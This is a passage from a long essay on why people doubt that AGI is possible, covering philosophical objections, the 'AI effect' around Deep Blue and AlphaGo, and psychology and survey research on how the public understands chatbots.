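A defender of the theorem might say that people can carry out any procedure with pen and paper, so human behaviour does include problems as hard as any. Guerzhoy answers that learning this behaviour may be easy if the data include what people write on the paper, and may be an unreasonable task if they don't. Nobody could learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, and we don't consider people less intelligent because of it.

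He claims only that nobody has proved that learning human behaviour is infeasible, not that it is feasible. A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of "human-like" and would have to account for the built-in biases that make real learning methods suit some kinds of data much better than others.

In his later paper, Guerzhoy adds that evolution is a physical process that produced creatures who can talk. He argues that if producing such creatures were an intractable problem, then either P = NP or something wildly improbable happened on Earth. His own criticism of the theorem suggests a third possibility, that evolution solved a manageable case of a problem that is intractable in general. Evolution took billions of years, so engineers won't necessarily be able to do the same work quickly.

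If the theorem did apply to human behaviour, it would rule out making a human-like AI by any method of training on what people do, not just present methods. It would not show that such an AI is impossible in principle. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that a machine could in principle have a mind like ours, though they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. The theorem would also leave room for an AGI that does intellectual work well but in ways unlike ours, perhaps after learning from its own practice as AlphaZero did.

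### Bodies and living things

Other critics think the argument from physics fails because the brain can't be considered in isolation. Dreyfus argued for decades that intelligence grows out of bodily skills that nobody can write down as rules. Landgrebe and Smith make a similar argument about practical intelligence, which operates below consciousness. They think nobody could ever supply training data for it.

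Popular versions often go further and tie intelligence to being alive. Kim's *Why I Don’t Believe in True AGI* appeared on the online forum LessWrong, where moderators delisted it for breaking their rules on text written by language models. Kim argues that a lion's roar from a loudspeaker in the living room doesn't terrify anyone, but the same roar in a forest might, because the listener could die. A program that labels a photograph of a lion with 99.7% accuracy has nothing to lose, so, according to Kim, it doesn't know what a lion means. Kim also argues that life can never be fully algorithmic, because an algorithm has to halt and a living thing resists halting.

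The point about halting is a confusion. In textbooks an algorithm has to finish, but many programs are meant to run forever, such as those that control a telephone network. The point about fear is harder to dismiss. One reader asked Kim to imagine replacing parts of someone's body, and then the neurons one at a time, with electronic substitutes, and to say at what stage the important thing disappears. If each substitute sends the same signals as the neuron it replaced, the person will go on talking and working exactly as before. Somebody may still insist that the fear is no longer real, but that is a claim about experience, and the person's abilities would be unchanged.

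Arguments that intelligence requires a body rule out different things depending on how much of a body they require. If intelligence has to develop through seeing and handling things, no chatbot will become an AGI but a robot might, so the argument is about present methods. If intelligence requires being mortal and made of living cells, no ordinary machine could have it. But it is hard to see why a system would need to fear death to diagnose a disease or draft a contract, so this stricter requirement is more plausible for consciousness than for AGI.

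### Objections to the definition

Two other critics question what AI researchers count as intelligence. The computer scientist Peter Denning criticised Turing's assumptions in 2026. Sandle (2026), reviewing the critique in *Has AI been chasing the wrong dream since Alan Turing?*, writes that Denning asks which parts of human intelligence "should not be mistaken for computation".

There may well be such parts, but a computer can often reproduce the results of a process that isn't computation. For example, computers predict eclipses to within seconds, even though the moon doesn't calculate its orbit. So an answer to Denning's question would count against AGI only if it identified an ability whose results no computer could match. Such an answer would support the claim about digital computers. Any other answer would support the view that a machine could do a person's work without really thinking.

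Unusually, the philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu has publicly revised his argument that AGI is impossible. He had taken AGI to mean an AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. He had argued that no machine could meet that standard because so much of what people do is local or secret. His examples included private versions of a language spoken only by two people in one bedroom, and the potions that a healer in the mountains of Madagascar prepares without witnesses.

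Readers objected, and in a follow-up on The Hinternet, his online magazine, he conceded that defenders of AGI must mean a system that could *learn* any such task. It need not already know Karakalpak, a Central Asian language, as long as it could work the language out as a human linguist might. No human could meet his original standard, since nobody knows every couple's private jokes. He also admitted that he had dropped the word "intellectual" from his definition partway through, which was how he had come to count small boys' teasing their mother by saying "bow!" instead of "cow!" as one of the tasks.

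On that last point, though, he wrote that he could "only double down". He thinks people hardly ever want to perform intellectual tasks for their own sake. They want to be admired, have sex, or prove a stepfather wrong, and the intellectual task is what remains once those motives are removed. In his view, technology companies benefit when we forget this, because forgetting it makes office work look like the whole of human life.

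His original argument, if sound, would have shown that AGI is impossible by definition for any machine. His revised argument is that AGI, even if someone builds it, would amount to much less than a human being. This doesn't show that AGI is impossible in any sense, since a person can accept it and still expect AGI next year.

### Whether believers rely on these arguments

Nobody knows how many of the people who deny that AGI is possible have heard of Gödel or the Chinese room, because pollsters haven't asked them for their reasons. People can hold the belief without these arguments. Jefferson raised his objection about sonnets in 1949, twelve years before Lucas published his paper and thirty-one years before Searle's.

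Arguments can still change people's minds. De Freitas and colleagues' two videos left people with very different views on whether robots could be conscious, so their earlier views can't have had much basis.

Psychologists who study moral judgment have tested more directly whether people's reasons come before their judgments. In a 2000 study, Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues told students about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, with contraception, and come to no harm. Most of the students said it was wrong. An interviewer then challenged each of their reasons, and many gave up the reasons but still said it was wrong. Some said they couldn't explain why. Edward Royzman and his colleagues later found that many people given this story didn't believe that no harm would follow, so they may have had a reason after all.

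Someone could run the same kind of interview about AGI, answering each of a doubter's arguments in turn to see whether the doubt shrinks. Smith-Ruiu went through something similar in public. He gave up the definition his argument depended on but remained as hostile to the idea of AGI as before. He is a single case, however, and a professional philosopher. The interviewer should also question believers, since most people who think AGI is possible have presumably never heard of Deutsch's principle.

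## How the meaning of intelligence shifts as machines advance

A person can also keep believing that machines will never be intelligent by changing what she counts as intelligence. Suppose she thinks that no machine can do anything that requires intelligence, and that playing chess well requires it. When a machine beats the world champion, she has to give up one of these beliefs, but she could give up either. If she decides that chess never required intelligence, she can keep her belief about machines, and she can do the same when a machine masters something else. This is the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence, or as central to being human, once machines have it.

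AI researchers have complained for decades that people stop calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. Krašovec's *The AI effect today* (2025) quotes the historian Pamela McCorduck, who wrote that each time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". Packt's *Always One Step Ahead* gives the computer scientist Larry Tesler's version of the complaint as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, blamed the loss of mystery, saying in a remark quoted in Prospect's *There's more to AI than meets the eye* (2002), "Every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical."

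Prospect's main example is handwriting recognition, which people stopped calling AI once it was a useful product. Much of that is only a change of label, because people tend to use the name "AI" for whatever is new. Someone who calls a mail-sorting machine "just software" may never have thought that reading postcodes took much intelligence. The AI effect matters to the dispute about AGI when someone has called an ability a sign of intelligence and then stops calling it one because a machine has it.

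### Chess before and after Deep Blue

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter commented on computer chess both before and after a machine mastered the game. Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* quotes his 1979 prediction that no program built only for chess would ever be able to beat everyone. Hofstadter thought a program that good would have general intelligence, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

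In February 1996 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," Hofstadter told the New York Times, in a report that The Spokesman-Review reprinted as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He now put the dividing line between humans and machines at music and literature, which he said required a soul.

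Other people quoted in the same report disagreed about what the machine had shown. Herbert Simon, who had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, was willing to describe what Deep Blue did as thinking. Searle called chess a trivial game because every position has a best move, and compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator. The forecaster Paul Saffo wondered what "the new arbitrary measure" would be, and suggested the board game Go or filling in a tax form without getting audited. Kasparov had been more impressed than most of the experts, and in *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* he described a pawn sacrifice by Deep Blue as his first glimpse of artificial intelligence.

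Deep Blue won the rematch in 1997. Brooks (2002) recounts in *Flesh and Machines* that Dreyfus first claimed no machine would ever beat him at chess, then lost to a program called MacHack in 1967. In Brooks's account, Dreyfus retreated to saying that no machine would beat a nationally ranked player, and later that none would beat the world champion. Dreyfus protested that critics had turned his description of 1960s programs into a prediction. But according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, he was still saying in 1992 that formidable chess computers would remain science fiction.

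Not everyone who dismissed Deep Blue had changed their standard for intelligence. David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, argued in *How Hard Is Chess*, during the rematch, that when a calculator adds, we conclude only "that arithmetic can be done without a mind", and that the same goes for chess. He thought computers could probably fake any human behaviour in the long run and might one day be better than people at nearly everything, but he expected them never to have minds. *No Ghost in the Machine*, an essay in The American Scholar, likewise argues that computers will keep performing amazing feats without thinking. Neither writer can fairly be accused of moving the goalposts, because neither set a standard that a machine could meet by performing well. For the same reason, Gelernter's view does not rule out AGI.

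Go is a similar but less well documented case. Krašovec observes that before 2016 computer scientists thought a victory over the best players was at least ten years away, because Go seemed to need something like artistic intuition. After DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol that year, critics pointed out that Go has fixed rules and is played in a closed environment, and one of them grouped it with chess as a "narrow domain of puzzles". But the people Krašovec quotes from after the match are not the ones who had said that Go needed intuition. A group can seem to have changed its standards when different members are speaking at different times. McCorduck's chorus has the same problem, so Hofstadter's case, which concerns one named person, is better evidence than many anonymous ones.

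### Explanations of the AI effect

Brooks thinks the cause is fear. By his account, Copernicus showed that humanity was not at the centre of the universe, and Darwin showed that it was not created separately. Now that machines are challenging the idea that only humans can reason, people fall back on emotion as their "last bastion of specialness". Brooks attributes this fear to several well-known critics of AI, including Searle, because he considers their arguments bad. But people can argue badly for other reasons. Even if the critics were afraid, their arguments could still be good.

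Krašovec attributes the denial of machine intelligence to a contradiction rather than a threat. People experience their own intelligence as awareness, so they find it hard to imagine one without the other. When a machine behaves intelligently, they feel that it must be aware but are also sure that it isn't, so they deny that it is intelligent. On this account, the denial should be strongest when machines are most capable, and Krašovec thinks it is now the normal reaction.

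Surveys of the public suggest otherwise. In YouGov's July 2026 poll, most Americans rated AI's thinking as equal to or better than the average person's, and many people believe chatbots have some consciousness. *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, in The New Atlantis, recalls Turing's prediction that by about 2000 people would speak of machines as thinking without hesitation. He was too early, but ordinary usage has moved in that direction. Nearly all of Krašovec's examples come from books and articles by critics of AI, whose views may not be typical of the public.

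### An experiment on what makes people human

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then both at Stanford, ran the largest set of experiments on the subject, five studies with 5,111 people in total. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that they got the idea from conversations about AlphaGo, in which people seemed defensive and kept turning to what AI couldn't yet do.

They first drew up a list of 20 human attributes, half of which they expected people to see in AI as well.

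| Shared with AI | Distinctive to humans |
|---|---|
| Doing computations | Having culture |
| Using language | Holding beliefs |
| Implementing rules | Having a sense of humor |
| Forecasting the future | Being moral |
| Using logic | Being spiritual |
| Communicating | Having desires |
| Recognizing faces | Feeling happy |
| Remembering things | Feeling love |
| Sensing temperatures | Having a personality |
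| Detecting sounds | Having relationships |

To check the sorting of the 20 attributes into shared and distinctive, the researchers asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. Respondents rated humans higher on all 20, but only slightly higher on the shared attributes and much higher on the distinctive ones.

In the main experiment, about 800 people read either "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or an article about the remarkable features of trees. They then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctive attributes higher ratings. With roughly 400 people in each group, a difference of about a seventh of a standard deviation would be statistically significant, so the result may reflect only a small change in people's idea of humanity.

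The effect also appeared in three further studies that addressed other explanations. One tested whether describing any non-human thing in human terms would have the same effect, and another tested whether participants were only giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. In the last, participants read no article, and a mention that AI was advancing was enough to raise the ratings.

Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people would downgrade the attributes they share with AI, but this did not happen. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they say that participants raised their ratings of distinctively human attributes and left those of logic and language unchanged. They named their finding "the AI Effect", but it is almost the reverse of what McCorduck described, which was critics demoting whatever a machine had just learned to do. The participants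 were also judging what is essential to being human, rather than to being intelligent. Someone who decides that love is more essential to humanity than she had thought has not denied that a machine could do all the intellectual work that people do.

The studies are also weak evidence that people answer as they do because they feel threatened. Drawing on social identity theory, which holds that people define their own group by contrast with others, Santoro and Monin suspected that AI makes people feel less special. But people would probably give the same answers without feeling threatened. Someone who has just read about horses and is asked what is essential to being a giraffe is likely to put more weight on the neck, even though she has no stake in the answer. All the participants took part before ChatGPT was released, and Santoro and Monin leave open whether people who now use such tools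 every day react in the same way.

Some people react in the opposite way. *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* (Dolan, 2025) describes experiments in which people who encountered machines with strong emotional intelligence came to see other humans as less human. PsyPost reports that in one experiment, an emotional, dancing robot had this effect when its abilities were similar to a person's. When the robot also had superhuman abilities such as X-ray vision, people saw humans as more human. A wish to stay special would not alone predict the first result, since people could have protected their status by calling the robot's emotions fake.

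### Judgments of art, arguments and rebuilt bodies

Artworks allow a more direct test, because researchers can keep the work the same and change only the name of its maker. Millet, Buehler and colleagues did this in four experiments with 1,708 people, reported in *Defending humankind* (2023). Participants liked the same work less, saw it as less creative and felt less awe when the label said that AI had made it. The effect was larger among people who believed that only humans can be creative.

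The label alone changed people's opinions, so the quality of the work can't account for the difference. Millet and colleagues conclude that people play down AI art to protect a worldview in which creativity belongs to humans. That is possible, but a person who already thinks machines can't be creative will see less creativity in a machine's picture without needing to protect anything, just as a collector may lose interest in a painting on learning that it is a forgery. To show that people are defending a worldview, researchers would have to show that they devalue the work more when they feel more threatened. The experiments do show that a belief in human uniqueness can be hard to change with evidence, because it affects how people see the works that might have changed their minds.

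*A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* makes a similar claim about reasoning. Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave students at a Chinese university two unlabelled passages about why children lack critical thinking. One was by a student and the other by Baidu's chatbot. In the first part of the study, about nine in ten students could tell which was which. In the second part, 204 students rated the logic of both passages and answered questions about AI writing. Half of them preferred the human passage, while 32% preferred the chatbot's. Cun and colleagues conclude that people's opinion of AI's logic influences their ratings.

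Their numbers don't support this very well. In the reported averages, the students who preferred the chatbot's passage had the lowest opinion of AI's logic (3.46, against 3.76 for those who preferred the human one), the opposite of what the conclusion requires. The students also gave their opinions of AI after reading the passages, so a poor passage could have lowered those opinions. The paper also credits its ethics approval to two British universities, although all of the researchers work in Shenzhen. The students' written comments are more convincing. Those who preferred the human passage overlooked its weak logic, while those who preferred the chatbot's believed its invented studies were real. Enthusiasm for AI seems to have distorted judgment about as much as doubt did.

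In *The Eternal Robot*, Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2020) held ability constant. They asked 481 people, mostly students or academics, to imagine a gradual change from human to robot or from robot to human. Half imagined a human whose parts were replaced one at a time with robotic parts that worked equally well, and the other half imagined a robot receiving human parts. The 20 steps covered the legs and heart but also memory, emotions and logical thinking. At the end, people rated the former human as 4% human and the former robot as 18% robot. When asked why the former robot was not yet fully human, 34% of that group gave a reason, most often that it had not come about naturally. In the other group, 12% gave a reason why the former human was not yet fully a robot.

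People seem to think a human can lose humanity more easily than a machine can gain it. Ullrich and colleagues suspected that treating robots as equals would threaten people's self-esteem, but they did not measure this threat. They describe the result as anchoring, meaning that people start from the first category they hear and adjust too little. Psychological essentialism would also explain it, since many participants felt that a thing's origin determines what it is. Under either explanation, participants were declining to call a machine "human" even though it was assumed to be able to do everything a human can. That is no reason to think that nobody could build such a machine.

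### When it is reasonable to change the test

Hofstadter's change of mind was largely justified. Chess seemed a good test of intelligence because people who play it brilliantly can also hold a conversation and plan a holiday. Deep Blue could do neither, and Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, points out that it couldn't even answer the question "What is checkmate?" The match showed that a machine could play superb chess without the general ability that chess was supposed to reveal.

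A made-up example shows why this counts as learning. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that a certain machine has general intelligence. You also think it has a 50% chance of beating the chess champion if it does, and only a 1% chance if it doesn't. If the machine wins, you should raise your estimate from 10% to about 85%. Then you look inside and find that it only searches through chess moves. You have learned that this machine is narrow and that narrow machines can win. If you now give a narrow machine a 50% chance as well, the next machine's victory isn't evidence either way about its general intelligence, and your estimate for it should stay at 10%.

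Looking inside a machine matters because it can reveal a narrow method. *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997) distinguishes narrowness from a much worse reason for dismissing Deep Blue. Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, agreed that Deep Blue was unintelligent because it was so narrow that it could not recognise a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. But many commentators called it unintelligent because it searched "blindly". McDermott replied that any real explanation of intelligence will break it down into steps that are not intelligent themselves, and that single brain cells don't understand chess either. The objection "it's only computation" could therefore be made against every machine that succeeds, so it is no evidence about any particular one.

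People who change the test after a machine passes it should also be less confident in the new test. Someone who was sure that chess required general intelligence, and was wrong, has less reason to trust the same feeling about music. Hofstadter eventually drew that lesson. In 2023 he said that newer AI systems had undermined some of his core beliefs, and that he found this frightening.

The best protection against evasion is for the doubter to specify the task, what counts as passing and what she will conclude if a machine passes, before any machine attempts it. After Deep Blue's victory, according to The Wilson Quarterly, the cognitive scientist Selmer Bringsjord said that the true test was the ability to create, for example by writing fiction. His reason was that chess can in theory be reduced to mathematical operations, and he named the new test long before machines could write good stories.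 But a test of fiction also needs judges who don't know who wrote what. Otherwise, as the experiments on art suggest, the result may depend on whether a story is labelled as the work of a human or a machine.

Often nobody set a standard beforehand, but one can still ask whether a machine's failure would have counted as evidence against its intelligence. Science Musings (1996) reports that most commentators were relieved when Kasparov won the first match against Deep Blue, because it seemed to prove that our brains were still superior. Anyone who took comfort from that victory could not honestly say, after he lost the rematch a year later, that chess has nothing to do with intelligence. One can also ask whether an objection applies to people. Lee Sedol and AlphaGo played Go by the same fixed rules, so the rules can't show that only Lee needed intelligence.

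Believers in AI change standards too. An article in Prospect quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's 1967 forecast that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". The article concedes that no artificial mind existed in 2002. It then proposes redefining AI as getting a machine to do something that used to need a human mind, and by that definition declares the field an outstanding success. This reverses the AI effect, because it lowers the standard after the field missed the original one.

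### Applying the criterion to mathematics

People who play down the proofs that machines have found might argue that mathematics is a special case because proofs are easy to check. This is a real discovery about mathematics as a test of intelligence, much like finding out how Deep Blue worked. But the revision is honest only if they also give up their arguments that relied on mathematical insight and say which tasks without checkable answers would change their minds.

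Landgrebe and Smith have made an exception for mathematics for years, so they would not be inventing one if they now explained the proofs by calling mathematics an orderly "logic system". But their October prediction about unfamiliar sequences did not exempt mathematics, so they should still count it as a failure.

Dembski's versatile robot, able to do everything from conversation to plumbing, is a more useful standard. He says only that such a robot would impress him, not that he would call it an AGI. If he said now how well it would have to do each job, and whether passing would change his mind about AGI, nobody could later accuse him of changing the standard.

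## What people know and see of AI

Most people who doubt that machines could match human intelligence have never tested one. Their rough idea of AI comes from using a chatbot, reading the news or writing a little code at school, and that idea seems to rule out real intelligence. Someone who knew nothing about AI would have little reason to be sure either way, so partial knowledge may explain some of the doubters' confidence.

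### The feeling of understanding

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed how easily people mistake a rough idea of how something works for an understanding of it. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024), participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, their ratings fell.

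Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. People overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta, so the illusion was not just general overconfidence.

Psychologists disagree about the cause. One suggestion is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how it works inside. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker, who asks "How does this work?" and wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Someone who writes emails with a chatbot every day may likewise mistake knowing how to use it for knowing how it works. Education doesn't prevent overconfidence. Gaviria and Corredor cite research in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics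 from their own field, such as object-oriented programming, but not everyday things such as wifi. Someone who learned to program twenty years ago may therefore be especially sure they know what a computer can do.

Anyone who says that machines can't think as people do is also making a claim about people. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) asked some online participants to rate how well they understood how a judge assesses the risk that a defendant will reoffend, a recruiter evaluates video interviews, or a radiologist diagnoses a disease from scans. Others rated how well they understood an algorithm that did the same job. Half of each group had to explain the process in detail first. The table shows the average ratings on a seven-point scale.

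| Decision | Human | Algorithm | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Job interviews | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Medical scans | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

People felt they understood the human much better than the algorithm, but most of that difference disappeared once they tried to explain what the human did. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found the same illusion about doctors in five experiments with 2,699 people (*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*).

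Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine making the decision themselves and assume that the judge or radiologist makes it the same way. To test this, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, and told others that it is very hard. Those told it was easy overrated their understanding of a judge by 1.38 points, compared with 0.48 for the others. The message made no reliable difference to how much participants overrated their understanding of an algorithm. In another experiment, participants who first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist overrated their understanding of one by much less.

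This could make machines look worse than they are when people compare them with humans. A person may say that a radiologist understands a scan while an algorithm only matches patterns, without knowing enough about radiologists to say what else they do. But the participants initially rated their understanding of algorithms as only middling, so they weren't certain how machines work. Bonezzi and colleagues also didn't ask what machines might one day be able to do.

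People can also feel that they understand an algorithm when they have learned nothing about it. *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* (Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak, 2024) found that believing an explanation was available was enough to make people feel this way, even if they never read it. Explanations of AI are now easy to find, and most people have presumably read few of them.

### "It only does what it is programmed to do"

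Many people think somebody wrote an AI system's rules or answers in advance. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found that 41.5% agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", while 33.3% disagreed. Some of those who agreed may have meant only that AI follows orders.

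The Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, asked people what an AI does when it answers a question. *How do people think AI works* (Mishra, 2026) reports that 45% thought it looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% that a human in the background writes each answer. Only 28% correctly chose that it guesses what words should come next based on patterns it has learned.

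If either of the two most popular wrong answers were right, it would be sensible to doubt that chatbots could lead to AGI. A database returns only what people have put into it, so nobody would expect it to make a discovery. Lovelace's objection, that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do, would apply in full.

A chatbot could not work by looking up stored answers. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all are gibberish, but even if only one in a trillion trillion made sense, no company could store an answer to each.

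Engineers train the model in two stages, which *Large Language Models* (2026) calls pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. In post-training, engineers train it further to shape its behaviour, for example by rewarding answers that people rate as helpful. People write some sample answers for this stage, but they can't write answers to questions that nobody has asked yet.

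The popular picture is partly right. Engineers choose the training text, the goal and the rewards. Many chatbots can also search the web, and models sometimes recite passages they have memorised. But engineers don't write the procedure that turns a new question into an answer. That is one reason they find it hard to stop models from making things up, because they can't just delete the false answers as they could if they had typed them in.

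Users have seen evidence of this themselves. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 53.3% said AI had given them a wrong answer that sounded real, and 67.6% rejected the idea that an internet connection stops AI from making things up. A database with no record of something normally returns nothing, whereas a chatbot may invent a plausible book by a real author. Many people evidently know that chatbots invent things without concluding that chatbots must do more than look things up.

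A correct description of AI can also lead people to deny that AGI is possible. "It only predicts the next word" describes a model's task, not how the model performs it, though it sounds like a limit on what the model can do. Sutskever has used the example of a detective novel that ends just as the detective is about to name the murderer. To predict the next word reliably, a reader would have to work out who did it. Claude also produced its text for the Riemann proof a piece at a time. The fact that a model predicts words doesn't imply that it will never predict well enough to equal a human, though a person can still argue that on other grounds.

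Such slogans can mislead experts too. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes how the slogans turn into "folk theories", which are informal and partly unspoken ideas of how a system works. It notes that researchers and policymakers hold these theories alongside their technical knowledge.

### Errors and uneven abilities

Turing thought people inferred what machines must be like from the machines they had seen. Today, the AI that people see is mostly chatbots. In Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is* (2026), about three in ten Americans said chatbots were the first technology that came to mind when they thought of AI, more than named any other technology. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 49% of American adults use chatbots.

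People's impressions of AI depend greatly on which chatbot they have used. Companies often reserve their best models for paying customers. Someone who tried ChatGPT in early 2023 and gave up on it remembers a system that is now several generations old, and has no reason to revise a bad impression of a product they no longer use.

Machines also make mistakes that a person of similar ability would not. In 2024, chatbots that could write working software often counted two r's in "strawberry" instead of three, largely because a language model receives text in chunks of several letters rather than letter by letter. A person who couldn't count to three couldn't write software, so it was natural to conclude that the software must be some kind of trick. Enthusiasts also wrongly expect a machine's abilities to go together as a person's do when they read a fluent essay and assume that the model that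 wrote it could also run a business.

Such mistakes are evidence that a particular system is not an AGI, but they are much weaker evidence about what later systems will do. Newer chatbots, for example, can count the r's in "strawberry".

People also seem to hold errors against machines more than against one another. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had people choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's, for example about how well business students would do. People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human. Participants thought humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice.

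The participants were right about that model, which was a fixed formula. They would be partly right about a chatbot, which usually learns nothing lasting from a user's correction. But its makers can train a better version, so a mistake that a person catches in one version doesn't show that AI will always make it.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in 2019 that ordinary people often gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm, so this distrust is not a general prejudice against machines. The difference may be that most people have seen a chatbot get something wrong, while Logg's participants usually hadn't seen the algorithm make a mistake.

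### What happens when people learn more

If people deny that machines can think because they misunderstand how AI works, a good explanation should change their minds. Chen, Kim and colleagues came close to testing this in *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*. They assigned 470 American adults with little knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos, or none. The videos were each under five minutes long and had the same narrator and explanation of how language models learn from data. The narrator then presented the models as machines that "simply predict what word comes next" in one video, as tools for jobs such as summarising text in another, and as companions in the third, saying that talking to them is like talking to a close friend.

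Participants then rated how capable language models are of 40 things, from doing computations to getting hungry, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Video | Average rating |
|---|---|
| None | 2.89 |
| Machines | 2.80 |
| Tools | 2.90 |
| Companions | 3.37 |

Only the companion video had a reliable effect. It also raised ratings for abilities it hadn't mentioned, from 2.66 to 3.05. The machine video made no reliable difference, even to ratings of the abilities closest to AGI, such as knowing things and working toward a goal. Hearing that a model merely predicts words, or that it learns from data, did not reliably change how capable people thought it was.

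Perhaps people who had seen no video already thought of the models as machines. Chen's participants were also unusually well educated, since 441 of the 470 had at least a bachelor's degree. And they rated present systems, so someone who gave low ratings may still have thought AGI possible. The videos that De Freitas and colleagues used had a much larger effect, but those contained explicit arguments that robots could or could not have minds.

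Nine months later the group repeated the experiment with 604 people. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the companion video had the same effect. This time participants also looked up facts using a language model's answers, and those who had watched the machine video were less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers. The video's explanation seems to have made them more careful without making them more dismissive.

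Comparing people who know different amounts about AI is another way to test whether ignorance is to blame. For *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) surveyed four groups, including LinkedIn users and business students. In each group, between 64% and 74% predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it more.

In these studies, people who knew less about AI were usually more receptive to it. The researchers gave people multiple-choice tests about AI and found that low scorers were more willing to have AI, rather than a human, do tasks such as inventing a recipe or a funny story. Students with low scores were also keener to use it for their essays. Across 27 countries, people were more receptive to AI where the workforce had less AI expertise, even after the researchers accounted for income, education and life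 expectancy.

Part of the reason seems to be that AI looks magical to people who don't know how it works. Low scorers agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and this agreement statistically accounted for some of the difference. For jobs that didn't seem to need distinctly human qualities, the pattern reversed and high scorers preferred AI.

People who know little about AI may want to use it without thinking it capable. Tully and colleagues asked 1,000 people how capable AI was of seven tasks, such as composing a song, driving a car and piloting a plane. Those who scored lower on a 17-question test of AI knowledge rated it less capable and feared it more. The difference in capability ratings was small. Someone who got five more questions right would typically rate AI about a third of a point higher on a seven-point scale.

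People who know less about AI think slightly less of its abilities, but the difference is too small for ignorance alone to explain firm denial. Many people who know very little are impressed by AI. The gap between how much people know and how much they think they know might matter more, but Tully and colleagues measured only actual knowledge. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI* (2025), Longoni says that readers often take the finding for a case of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate themselves, but that the group has no data on how much participants thought they knew.

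### Does using AI change people's minds?

YouGov found that heavy users of AI rate it more highly against humans than other people do, but this doesn't show whether the heavy use or the high rating came first. Using AI doesn't seem to teach people how it works. In the Searchlight Institute's poll, 27% of regular users chose the correct description of how AI works, compared with 28% of all respondents, and 44% of regular users thought that it looks up answers in a database.

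Changes over time don't suggest that using AI makes people more favourable to it, either. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026. The share who trust its information most or almost all of the time barely changed, at 21%, while the share who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. People who began using AI that year may have been more sceptical than earlier users, which could hide changes of mind among individuals. Trust is also an imperfect guide to beliefs about AGI, since a person may distrust a chatbot's facts and still expect later systems to outperform every human.

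There is a little more evidence that people's attitudes affect their use of AI. Tully and colleagues found that people who were readier to adopt new technology in general reported using AI more, although the correlation was weak (r = .17), and that readiness probably predates chatbots. The claim that sceptics would change their minds if they tried the latest model is a guess until someone tests it. Researchers could do so by giving a random half of a group several months' access to a leading model and asking everyone about AGI before and after.

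### Past forecasts and company claims

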